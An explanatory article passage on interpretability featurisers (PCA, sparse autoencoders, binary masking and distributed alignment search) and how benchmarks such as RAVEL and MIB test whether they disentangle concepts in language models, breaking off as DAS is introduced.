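# Supervised and unsupervised featurisers for disentangling concepts in language models

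## What a featuriser is and how disentanglement is tested

A featuriser is a function that re-expresses a language model's internal vectors in new coordinates. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a neural network's outputs by the computation inside it, build featurisers in the hope that each concept the model works with, such as a city's continent or a verb's tense, will have its own coordinates. If so, they can change one concept without changing the others, and they call the representation disentangled.

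Some featurisers learn only from a model's unlabelled internal vectors. Others learn from counterfactuals, which are examples of what the model should output if one concept were different and everything else stayed the same. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds on one language model and found that the counterfactually trained ones separated concepts better. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more tasks and models, also found that a counterfactually trained method performed best.

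### Hidden vectors and neurons

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token. Llama 2 7B, the model Huang and colleagues tested, has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 entries. The parts of a layer add their results to the vector they receive instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer can affect later layers only through the residual stream, so it is a convenient place to look for a concept. Researchers also have to choose which token's vector to examine. Huang and colleagues used the last token of the entity's name (for "Paris" this is the fragment "is"), because earlier studies suggested that a model gathers information about the entity there.

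In practice, each entry of the vector, loosely called a "neuron" in this literature, is polysemantic, meaning that it helps represent several concepts. One reason is that a single residual stream probably carries more variables at once than it has dimensions, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) remark in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. But a toy network in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough dimensions.

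The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Between input and output sit two neurons, which hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94\,x_1 + 0.34\,x_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output step undoes the rotation and checks whether the two recovered values add up to 2. The rotation loses no information, but each neuron mixes both inputs. Suppose the network runs on (0, 1) and we want to change the first input to 1 inside the network without changing the second. If we copy over the value of y₁ from a run on (1, 0), which is 0.94, the hidden vector becomes (0.94, 0.94), which un-rotates to roughly (0.56, 1.20). The first input has moved only about halfway, the second has also changed, and the network still outputs 0 because the sum is 1.77. If we instead rotate both hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, copy the first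 coordinate, and rotate forward again, we get exactly the hidden vector for (1, 1), and the network outputs 1.

The backward rotation is a featuriser, and the first coordinate after it is a feature.

### Featuriser, inverse and feature

A featuriser $\mathcal{F}$ maps a hidden vector of d numbers to a point in a space with k coordinates, and a feature is a set of those coordinates proposed as the place where a concept is stored. Mueller and colleagues use this definition in *MIB* so that one vocabulary covers very different proposals. If the featuriser leaves the vector unchanged, a feature is a set of neurons. If it rotates the vector, a feature is a set of directions that may involve all the neurons. The new space can also be much larger than the old one, and a feature may consist of one coordinate or a couple of thousand.

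The inverse, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$, maps the vector back to its original coordinates after a change, because the model's later layers can only work in those coordinates. For a rotation, the inverse is exact up to rounding. Other featurisers come with a decoder trained to rebuild the original vector as closely as it can. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) stress that such a decoder is not a literal inverse, since some information is lost. This reconstruction error can change the model's output in ways unrelated to the concept being tested, and Huang and colleagues warn that an interpretation becomes less faithful to the model as the error grows. One remedy, which Mueller, Lee and colleagues use, is to compute the error on the unchanged vector and add it back after the change.

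### The interchange intervention

The test of a proposed feature is an experiment on the running model. It needs two inputs: a base, on which the model runs, and a source, from which the feature's value comes. The experimenter first runs the model on the source, applies the featuriser to the hidden vector at the chosen layer and token, and records the value of the feature. Then the model runs on the base up to the same layer. There the experimenter applies the featuriser again, overwrites the feature with the recorded value, keeps all other coordinates, maps the result back with the inverse and lets the model finish. Huang and colleagues write the outcome as

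$$\mathrm{II}(M, F, x, x') = \tau\big(M_{F \leftarrow f'}(x)\big)$$

where M is the model, F the feature, x the base, x′ the source, f′ the value that F takes on the source, and τ the token that the model predicts at the end. The operation is called an interchange intervention; many papers use the broader term activation patching.

When the feature is a linear subspace, the whole procedure collapses into one line. Let P be the matrix that projects a vector onto the subspace. The new hidden vector is

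$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

so the source supplies the part inside the subspace and the base supplies everything else.

Why take the value from a second input at all, when one could set the feature to any number? Most conceivable settings of a hidden vector never occur on any input, and what a model does in such a state says little about what it does normally. A value recorded from a real input is at least one that the feature can take. (The combination of the source's feature with the base's remainder may still be new to the model, so the safeguard is partial.)

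Huang and colleagues illustrate the test with Paris and Tokyo. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", which the model normally completes with "Europe", and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If the proposed feature holds the continent, putting its value from the Tokyo run into the Paris run should make the model output "Asia". The source prompt does not mention continents, so the swap can only work if the hidden vector at "Tokyo" carries the continent whether or not the prompt is about it. They then make the same swap with the base prompt "People in Paris speak", where the output should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the feature carries the language along with the continent, so it represents something like "Tokyo" rather than "Asia".

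### Cause, Iso and Disentangle

Two of the three scores in RAVEL count how often each half of this experiment succeeds. Take an attribute A, such as continent, with a proposed feature F. Write E for the base's entity, E′ for the source's entity, and A with a subscript for the true value, so that the continent of Paris is A_E. The Cause score is the share of interventions, on prompts about A, after which the model outputs the source entity's value:

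$$\mathrm{Cause} = \Pr\big(\mathrm{II}(M, F, x, x') = A_{E'}\big)$$

The Iso score (for isolation) uses prompts x* about the other attributes A*, and counts how often the base entity's value survives the same swap. It is an average over all n − 1 other attributes of that type of entity:

$$\mathrm{Iso} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A} \Pr\big(\mathrm{II}(M, F, x^*, x') = A^*_E\big)$$

The Disentangle score is the plain average of the two, ½(Cause + Iso).

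The effective baseline for Disentangle is 50%, which a method can score without separating anything. A feature with no coordinates leaves every output unchanged, so Iso is near 1, Cause is near 0, and Disentangle is near 50%. A feature so large that it replaces the city's whole identity has, at best, Cause near 1 and Iso near 0, which again puts Disentangle near 50%.

The highest achievable score is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues point out that two attributes may not be fully separable inside a given model, in which case no method can reach 1 on both scores. This is plausible for some of their attribute pairs. For example, a city's country determines its continent, so a perfect "country" feature would have to let us change Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe. A model may well have no internal state that corresponds to this. The scores are therefore fairly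 good for comparing methods on the same model, but we can't tell from a middling score alone whether the featuriser failed or the two attributes aren't fully separable in the model.

*Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) uses all three scores for a different family of tasks, again with a half-and-half average. SAEBench, a test suite for one kind of unsupervised featuriser, contains an adaptation of RAVEL that uses the names differently. As *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes it, "disentangle" there refers to the effect on the other attribute and "isolation" to the combined score, nearly the reverse of the usage above. The adaptation also switches parts of the representation off instead of swapping in values from a source, so its scores are not comparable with those from the original RAVEL.

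### Agreement with a small causal model

RAVEL deals with stored facts. Researchers also test claims about intermediate steps in a calculation, where the expected output after a swap is less obvious. They get the expected output from a causal model, a small program with named variables that implements a possible solution to the task. They make the same swap on a variable in the program and on the proposed feature in the language model, then compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the two outputs match.

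*MIB* uses two-digit addition as its worked example. The causal model adds the units, stores whether there is a carry in a variable, and then adds the tens and the carry. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, which has a carry (7 + 5 = 12), and the source is 30 + 47, which has none (0 + 7 = 7). With the source's value in the carry variable, the causal model still writes 2 in the units place but adds only 1 + 2 in the tens, so it outputs 32 instead of 42. If the language model also outputs 32 after the matching swap of its feature, that pair counts as a success. Neither 17 + 25 nor 30 + 47 equals 32, so the model is unlikely to output 32 by copying the source's result or by ignoring the swap.

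Whether a swap can distinguish between two hypotheses depends on the choice of pair. In another *MIB* task, multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then fetches the letter printed there. Muratore and Mathis give an example in which the base has options labelled X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the source has options labelled K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. If the feature holds the position, the swap should produce "A", the base's fourth label. If it holds the answer letter, the swap should produce "D". If the source had used the same labels in the same order as the base, both hypotheses would have predicted "A", and the pair could not have distinguished them.

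Muratore and Mathis also observe that the accuracy depends on the causal model only through its output, so two causal models that give the same answers under all the tested swaps get the same score. High accuracy is therefore evidence that a feature plays a certain role in producing answers, but weaker evidence for any particular account of the steps around it.

RAVEL fits the same scheme. Its implicit causal model stores each attribute of the entity in a separate variable and outputs whichever one the prompt is about. Muratore and Mathis state this as a gated rule. After a swap of the continent, the expected answer is the source's if the base prompt is about the continent, and the base's own otherwise. Cause is the agreement with this rule on prompts about the swapped attribute (gate open), and Iso is the agreement on the other prompts (gate closed). The two are kept separate because cities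 in RAVEL have six attributes, so in a combined score with equal numbers of prompts for each, a feature that did nothing would agree with the causal model about five times in six.

### How RAVEL is built

RAVEL stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. The dataset has five entity types, and every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. The last two columns of the table show what remained of the dataset after Huang and colleagues adapted it to Llama 2 7B.

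| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Entities kept | Templates kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 | 800 | 90 |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 | 60 |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 | 40 |
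| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 | 30 |

The attributes deliberately vary in how closely they are related. Country determines continent but not the reverse, and timezone suggests the country without determining it. Latitude and longitude are only loosely related, but both are numbers, so a method cannot tell them apart by the form of the answer. The attributes also vary in how many values they can take, from two textures or six continents to 317 longitudes and a separate past tense for each of the 986 verbs.

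The prompts are either attribute prompts or entity prompts. An attribute prompt names an entity and leaves the value of an attribute to be filled in. It can be a sentence ("Paris is in the continent of") or an unfinished data record with the city filled in and the continent left empty. Some attribute prompts begin with a solved example for another entity. Entity prompts, which come from Wikipedia, only mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city". The base is always an attribute prompt, so that there is an answer to check. The source can be either kind, and it can be about a different attribute from the one being tested.

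Both scores compare the model's output with the true value, so they make sense only where the model already gets the fact right. Huang and colleagues therefore kept the entities and templates on which Llama 2 7B was most accurate, which left 2,800 entities, with accuracy between 94% and 97% depending on their type. They accepted a latitude or longitude within two degrees, and checked open-ended answers such as a verb's definition by hand. *MIB* similarly drops every pair in which the model gets either input wrong. Neither benchmark therefore tests how concepts are arranged when the model is wrong.

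RAVEL splits its data in two ways to test whether a feature generalises beyond the examples used to find it. The Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same templates throughout. The Context setting splits the templates in the same proportions and keeps the entities the same. A feature that captured only something specific to each training city could do well in the Context setting but would fail in the Entity setting.

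The published results examine only the last token of the entity's name, one layer at a time. Huang and colleagues mention this as a simplification, because a model could spread an attribute over several tokens. Later work has often studied the same token position in a different model. For example, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies RAVEL to the language attribute of cities in Llama 3.1 8B.

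### Causal and correlational measures

An older method that takes less compute is to train a probe, usually a linear classifier, to predict the concept from the hidden vector. High accuracy shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. For example, a hidden vector might hold the continent twice, in two separate sets of coordinates, while later layers use only one of them. A probe on the unused copy would be perfectly accurate, even though swapping that copy would not change the model's output.

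Probe accuracy can also be misleading about what information a vector contains. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes for all the attributes in RAVEL at layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. The probes were 99% or 100% accurate for every attribute on unseen prompts about familiar entities. On unseen entities, the continent probe still reached 96%, but the latitude probe dropped to 18%. The latitude probe had probably learned to recognise individual cities and attach the right number to each, which it could do even if the vector did not represent latitude.

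Two other correlational measures come from research on disentangled representations, and both require a featuriser. Researchers in that field study identifiability, which is whether the data and the stated assumptions determine the underlying factors, up to their order and scale. The mean correlation coefficient tests for this kind of recovery. For each concept, one finds the single coordinate whose activity correlates most strongly with the concept on training data, then measures that coordinate's correlation with the concept on test data. The score is the average over concepts. By this measure, a representation is disentangled if each concept has a single coordinate that rises and falls with it. A concept cleanly represented by several coordinates will still score badly, whereas RAVEL allows a feature to have any number of coordinates.

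The other measure is DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts from a table of how much each coordinate contributes to predicting each concept. Disentanglement is high when a coordinate's contributions all go to one concept. For coordinate i it equals 1 − H(Pᵢ), where Pᵢ is the coordinate's row of the table, scaled to add up to 1, and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the row is spread. Completeness applies the same formula to the columns, and is high when one coordinate is enough to predict a concept. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe on all the coordinates together. An extended version, DCI-ES, adds explicitness, which is high when a very simple probe does as well as a powerful one. A representation can score high on disentanglement even if each concept is spread over dozens of coordinates, as long as no coordinate contributes to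 two concepts.

None of these definitions mentions what the model outputs, and this omission matters. Mueller, Lee and their co-authors generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, and trained several unsupervised featurisers on the hidden vectors of two small models. The featurisers scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, though low on completeness, which suggested that changing a coordinate would affect only one concept. When the researchers raised the best coordinate for each concept, the intended concept changed as expected, but in most cases so did several unrelated ones. Separate probes on the same models could detect each concept while performing at chance on the rest, so the interference probably came from the featurisers and not from the models representing the concepts together.

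This experiment is a causal test, but a rougher one than an interchange intervention. It set a coordinate to five times the largest value seen in training, which no ordinary input would produce, and measured the effect with probes on the model's final layer instead of by the words the model produced. Some of the interference may be due to making such a large change.

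## How PCA and sparse autoencoders build features without labels

RAVEL and MIB both test two unsupervised featurisers, principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Each method starts from a large collection of hidden vectors that aren't labelled with the concepts they represent. PCA finds the directions in which these vectors vary most. An SAE learns a long list of directions and can rebuild any of the vectors by adding up only a few of them.

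### Principal component analysis

PCA begins by centring the data. Take N hidden vectors with d entries each, compute their average μ, and subtract it from every vector. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix,

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i-\mu)(h_i-\mu)^\top$$

whose entry in row j and column k measures how strongly neurons j and k rise and fall together. Along any direction p of length one, the variance of the data is pᵀCp. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among the directions at right angles to the first, and so on until there are d components. (In the language of linear algebra, they are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances are its eigenvalues.)

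With the components as the columns of a matrix P, the featuriser and its inverse are

$$\mathcal{F}(h) = P^\top(h-\mu), \qquad \mathcal{F}^{-1}(f) = Pf+\mu$$

Since the columns are perpendicular and have length one, PPᵀ is the identity matrix, and the inverse returns the original vector up to rounding error. Most people know PCA as a way to compress data by keeping only the first k coordinates, which preserves as much variance as any projection onto k dimensions can. A featuriser keeps all d coordinates, so it loses no information, and the only question is whether the new axes line up with concepts better than the neurons did.

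For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues also divide each neuron's centred value by its standard deviation, so that a few neurons with very large values can't dominate the first components. They undo this scaling after the intervention. They compute the components separately for each entity type. Fixing all the axes takes more vectors than neurons, because N centred vectors vary in at most N − 1 directions. With 100 examples from a model with 4,096 neurons, 3,997 of the axes would be arbitrary.

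The toy network from the previous section stores two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. PCA finds the rotated axes if the inputs are uncorrelated and one varies more than the other, for example if x₁ is 1 half of the time and x₂ only a tenth of the time. If all four combinations of the inputs are equally common, the variance is the same in every direction, so PCA can't single out the 20-degree axes. If the two inputs usually agree, the direction of largest variance is their sum and the other component is their difference, so both components mix the inputs. Real concepts are often correlated, as a city's country and continent are.

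PCA also uses only the hidden vectors, so its components don't reflect what the model does with those vectors. Later layers might not use a high-variance direction at all, and the model's answer might depend on a direction with very little variance.

PCA can't produce more axes than there are neurons. If a model stores more concepts than that, no rotation can give each one its own axis.

### Sparse autoencoders

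An SAE is a small neural network that rebuilds its own input. The encoder turns a hidden vector h into M numbers, where M is usually several times d, and the decoder turns them back into a vector of the original size:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two b's are learned offsets. The columns of W_d form the dictionary. Each column is a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model is thought to have.

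Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, give the standard loss, here for a set X of training vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{h\in X}\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, an SAE with twice as many latents as neurons could reconstruct every vector perfectly without finding any new features, by using one latent for each neuron's positive values and another for its negative values. The penalty pushes small values down as hard as large ones, so latents that contribute little to the reconstruction end up at exactly zero.

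The sparsity penalty only works if something limits the length of the dictionary's columns. Otherwise the network could halve every latent and double every column, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser. McDougall and colleagues rescale the columns to length one after every training step.

A small example shows the reason for having more latents than neurons. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two neurons, along directions 120 degrees apart:

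$$d_1=(1,\,0), \quad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

PCA gives two axes for the three concepts. An SAE with three latents can take the dot product of the hidden vector with each concept's direction and apply ReLU. If only the first concept is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the latents are (1, 0, 0) and the decoder returns exactly d₁, the first concept's direction. The other two concepts work in the same way.

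If the first two concepts are present together, the latents are (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the rebuilt vector has the right direction but half the right length. If all three are present, their directions cancel out, and the hidden vector is the same as when none are present. The scheme therefore relies on few concepts being present at once. That seems reasonable for language, since a sentence about Paris is unrelated to most of the concepts a model represents. But a description can use few directions without using the model's own concepts, and a later section discusses whether sparsity is enough to identify those.

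Huang and colleagues trained their own SAEs for RAVEL. For each entity type, they sampled 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mentioned an entity from the training set, and recorded Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional hidden vector at the place where they would later intervene. The dictionary had 16,384 latents, four for each dimension of the hidden vector. Its two matrices hold about 134 million weights, which is a lot to learn from 100,000 sentences. Public SAEs are usually trained on billions of tokens. But a dictionary trained only on sentences about cities doesn't need latents for computer code or French grammar, and it isn't obvious whether this makes up for the smaller training set.

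### The main variants

The L1 penalty increases with the size of the active latents as well as their number, so the SAE can lower its loss by making them all somewhat too small. To correct this, several variants determine which latents are active separately from how active they are.

A top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each vector, setting the rest to zero. The researcher chooses the sparsity directly, but every vector gets the same number of latents, however simple or complicated the text. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents over a batch, so some vectors can use more than others.

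A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a latent with a value of 0.3 becomes 0, and one with a value of 0.8 stays at 0.8. An ordinary ReLU could also set the first latent to 0 after subtracting 0.5 from both, but this would reduce the second to 0.3. McDougall and colleagues combine JumpReLU with a penalty on the L0 norm, the number of active latents. A tiny change in a threshold doesn't affect this number unless the threshold crosses a latent's value, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the threshold is zero almost everywhere, and they train the thresholds with an approximate gradient instead.

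Gated SAEs serve the same goal by computing two encoder outputs for each latent. One determines whether the latent is active and the other determines how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first.

Choosing an activation function also means assuming something about how concepts are arranged. Mueller, Lee and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that ReLU SAEs suit concepts that a flat boundary can separate, while top-k SAEs suit concepts that differ in angle. If we ignore the offsets, doubling a hidden vector doubles all its latents, so the same k remain the largest.

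End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the language model's output. Training puts the rebuilt vector into the model and penalises the change in its predicted probabilities for the next token. The standard loss treats all errors of the same size alike, even if one ruins the model's answer and another has no effect. Chaudhary and Geiger tested two end-to-end SAEs, one of which also had to reproduce the hidden vectors in later layers. McDougall and colleagues used the method only to fine-tune a few of their SAEs after ordinary training. End-to-end training still needs no labels, since the target is the model's own output on the same text, and it accounts for effects on the output, which PCA and ordinary SAEs leave out. But it only requires the SAE to preserve the output when nobody edits the latents, which does little to push separate concepts into separate latents.

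Matryoshka SAEs divide the dictionary's latents into nested groups during training, for instance the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and the first 16,000. Each group must rebuild the whole vector without the latents outside it. The smallest group has few latents to do this with, so it tends to learn general concepts and leave the details to the rest. This is meant to stop general concepts from splitting into specific ones as the dictionary grows.

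In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained seven SAE variants under matched conditions, with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on one layer each of two small models. In a March 2025 update, they report that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures, including their version of RAVEL, but slightly worse on the traditional trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The advantage was clearest in the largest dictionaries and might disappear in smaller ones. They found it hard to distinguish between the variants that mainly improve reconstruction, including top-k, gated and JumpReLU. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether an SAE has separated concepts, even though SAE training mainly optimises it.

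### Public suites in 2026

Few researchers now train an SAE from scratch for every experiment. MIB took its SAEs from two public suites, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) introduced a suite for the whole Gemma 3 family, which McDougall and colleagues describe in a technical paper. The SAEs use JumpReLU and Matryoshka training and cover every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their dictionaries have 16,000 to a million latents, of which 10 to 150 are active on average.

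In May 2026, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models released their own suite of SAEs, described in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). It contains top-k SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 16 to 64 latents per neuron and k set to 50 or 100. The team had to work around two common problems. Some latents never become active, so the team added a small extra loss to keep these "dead" latents in use. A few hidden vectors, most often at the first token of a text, are so long that they would dominate the reconstruction error, so the team removed them from the training data.

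Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse SAEs and the texts that activate each latent, also lists sets for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, including BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The designs in common use are thus top-k, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, or combinations of them. Researchers continue to propose others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes latents that each have their own timescale, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs for chunks of text instead of single tokens. McDougall and colleagues write that they are now less excited about research into new architectures than about using SAEs for practical tasks, such as debugging strange behaviour in models.

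### Editing with an approximate inverse

An SAE's decoder is an approximate inverse of its encoder, and researchers measure what is lost in two main ways. The fraction of variance unexplained divides the reconstruction error by the error from using the average vector as every reconstruction, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the average. The other measure is the rise in the language model's prediction error when the rebuilt vector replaces the real one. The second matters more for interventions, because a small reconstruction error can damage the output if it falls in a direction that later layers use.

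There are still two ways to run an interchange intervention. The simpler is to swap the chosen latents, decode, and pass the rebuilt vector to the next layer. Huang and colleagues in effect use this method, because they define the SAE's inverse as the decoder alone. Karvonen and colleagues also insert the decoded latents in their version of RAVEL. They describe moving the selected latents' values from Tokyo to Paris, which is a swap, whereas the later critique mentioned in the previous section describes the test as switching latents off.

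With this method, the output can change even if the experimenter swaps nothing. An empty feature would no longer necessarily have an Iso score near 1, and an SAE could fall below the 50% baseline just because it reconstructs vectors poorly.

The other way is the remedy from the previous section, adding the base input's reconstruction error back after the edit, which MIB also uses. Writing F for the set of swapped latents, the new hidden vector is

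$$h_{\text{new}} = W_d f_{\text{edited}} + b_d + (h_{\text{base}}-\hat{h}_{\text{base}}) = h_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i\in F}\big(f_i^{\text{source}}-f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\,d_i$$

where dᵢ is the dictionary's i-th column. Everything the SAE failed to rebuild cancels out, and the intervention adds or removes only the directions of the swapped latents. If F is empty, the base vector doesn't change at all. Steering, in which researchers push a model towards a concept, has the same form. The Qwen Team write it as h + αd, where the experimenter chooses the number α instead of taking it from a source input.

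Adding the error back doesn't make the SAE a better description of the model. If the error contains part of the information about a city's continent, that part still comes from the base after the swap, so the model might keep answering "Europe" even if the experimenter swaps every latent.

Neither method makes latents independent in the way that the coordinates of a rotation are. In the two-neuron example above, suppose only the second concept is present and we switch on the first latent as well. The hidden vector becomes d₁ + d₂, and encoding it again gives 0.5 for both latents instead of 1. The dictionary's directions overlap, so adding one of them changes the values the encoder computes for the others. Whether this matters depends on how later layers extract the concepts.

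### Choosing the coordinates

At this point the researcher has 4,096 components or 16,384 latents and needs labels to find out which of them, if any, represent a city's continent.

Huang and colleagues train a linear probe to predict the attribute from the new coordinates f, with an L1 penalty on its weights θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top f(x),\,A_{E_x}\big) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

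CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of a classifier's error, and A with its subscript is the correct value of the attribute for the entity in prompt x. The penalty drives most of the probe's weights to zero, just as the penalty in an SAE drives most of its activations to zero. The feature is the set of coordinates with weights above a small cut-off. A weaker penalty gives a larger feature, and the strengths tested gave features ranging from about 1% to about half of the coordinates.

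For SAEs, the best strength differed between attributes. For PCA, the probe mostly chose the components with the highest variance, whatever the size of the feature, and the largest feature scored best for most attributes. This suggests that PCA hadn't gathered an attribute into a few components, but the selection method may partly explain the result. An L1 penalty favours high-variance coordinates unless they are rescaled first, because a small weight on a coordinate with a wide range affects the prediction as much as a large weight on one with a narrow range.

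Selecting latents by probe also has the weakness described earlier, that probes measure prediction and not effect on the output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the latents that detect a concept in the input often differ from those that control it in the output. For their steering experiments, they therefore ranked latents by gradient attribution. They trained a probe for the concept on the model's final layer, calculated how much a small change in each latent would affect the probe's result, and multiplied that by the latent's current value. This estimates each latent's effect without intervening on each one separately, but it also needs labels to train the probe.

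The Qwen Team describe two other selection methods. The first compares each latent's average value on texts that show a property with its average on texts that do not. The second gives a language model the texts that activate a latent most strongly and has it write a short description of what they share. The second method needs no labelled examples, but someone still has to decide which description matches the concept, and the description may be wrong.

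MIB selects coordinates with a mask trained on counterfactuals. The training finds which coordinates to swap so that the model gives the intended output, rather than which ones predict the concept; the next section explains how this works. Chaudhary and Geiger do the same with four public SAEs for GPT-2 small, an early and much smaller language model, to separate a city's country from its continent. The SAEs stay fixed, and only the choice of latents depends on the counterfactuals.

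"Unsupervised" therefore describes the feature space, not the whole procedure. Huang and colleagues list the supervision for PCA and SAEs as "None", although the probe that picks the coordinates learns from attribute labels. Even the feature space depends on some human choices in RAVEL, because they collected the training vectors separately for each entity type, such as cities or verbs.

In RAVEL, an SAE feature differs from a counterfactually trained subspace both in the directions available and in how researchers chose among them, so either difference could explain a low SAE score. In MIB, counterfactuals also guide the choice of SAE latents, so any remaining gap is better evidence that the SAE's directions are the cause.

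## How training on counterfactuals finds features

Binary masking (DBM) uses counterfactual examples to select coordinates in a given space, as MIB does with principal components or SAE latents. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses such examples to learn new directions. Both methods leave the language model's weights unchanged and adjust only which parts of its activations the experimenter swaps.

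### What a training example contains

A training example has four parts: a base input, a source input, the concept to change, and the output that the model should give after the swap. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, illustrate this with Nobel laureates. The model has to complete the base prompt "Albert Einstein studied the field" with an academic subject, and the source input is a sentence that mentions Marie Curie. If the concept to change is the field of study, the output should be "chemistry". If it is the birth year, the output should still be "physics", because swapping the birth year should leave Einstein's field unchanged.

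The experimenter can look up the labels for stored facts like these in a table of attributes, but uses a causal model to generate labels for the steps of a calculation. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gave a language model a price range and an amount, and asked it to answer "Yes" if the amount was in the range and "No" otherwise. One hypothesis was that the model checks the lower and upper limits separately. Suppose the base has a range of $2.50 to $7.50 and an amount of $1.50, which is too low, and the source has a range of $3.50 to $8.50 and an amount of $9.50, which is too high. The correct answer to both is "No". But if we copy only the result of the lower-limit check from the source to the base, the base passes both checks, so the label is "Yes".

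A short program can produce thousands of such examples, and Wu and colleagues trained on 20,000. MIB's multiple-choice task has only about 100. In both cases the label is an output, so nobody has to know in advance where the concept is in the hidden vector or what its values look like there.

### Binary masking

A hidden vector with 4,096 neurons has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible sets of neurons to swap, so we can't try them all. Nor can we use gradient descent directly, because a neuron is either in the set or out of it, and there is no small step between the two. DBM gets around this by giving each coordinate a gate that can be partly open during training:

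$$h_{\text{new}} = \big(1-\sigma(m/T)\big)\circ h_{\text{base}} + \sigma(m/T)\circ h_{\text{source}}$$

Here m is a vector with one learned number per coordinate, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A gate of 0.88 means the new value is 88% the source's and 12% the base's.

The temperature T determines how sharp the gates are. In RAVEL, Huang and colleagues lower it gradually from 0.01 to 0.0000001. A coordinate with m = 0.02 has a gate of 0.88 at the start and practically 1 by the time T reaches 0.001. While the temperature is high, a small change in m changes the output a little, so training has a gradient to follow. At the end, nearly all the gates are fully open or fully shut, as they must be in an ordinary interchange intervention.

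The loss for changing attribute A is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\tau(M_{h\leftarrow h_{\text{new}}}(x)),\,A_{E'}\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's prediction after the swap and the source entity's value. The second term keeps the feature small by pulling every entry of m towards 0, where the gate is half open at any temperature. Huang and colleagues count a coordinate as part of the feature only if its gate ends up almost fully open, so coordinates that don't help to produce the label are left out. A λ of about 0.001 worked best.

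Huang and colleagues call this method "differential binary masking" and apply it to neurons. They trace the idea to several papers from 2020 onwards. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues call it "desiderata-based masking" and apply it to neurons, principal components and SAE latents. Both names are abbreviated to DBM. A mask can only select from the axes of the space it is applied to. In the toy network from the first section, which stores its two inputs after a 20-degree rotation, no choice of neurons lets us change one input without also changing the other.

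### Distributed alignment search

DAS removes this restriction. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it as a way to learn a rotation by gradient descent. In the compact form that Huang and colleagues use, the thing to be learned is a matrix W with k rows, each a direction in the space of hidden vectors. The rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. The swap is

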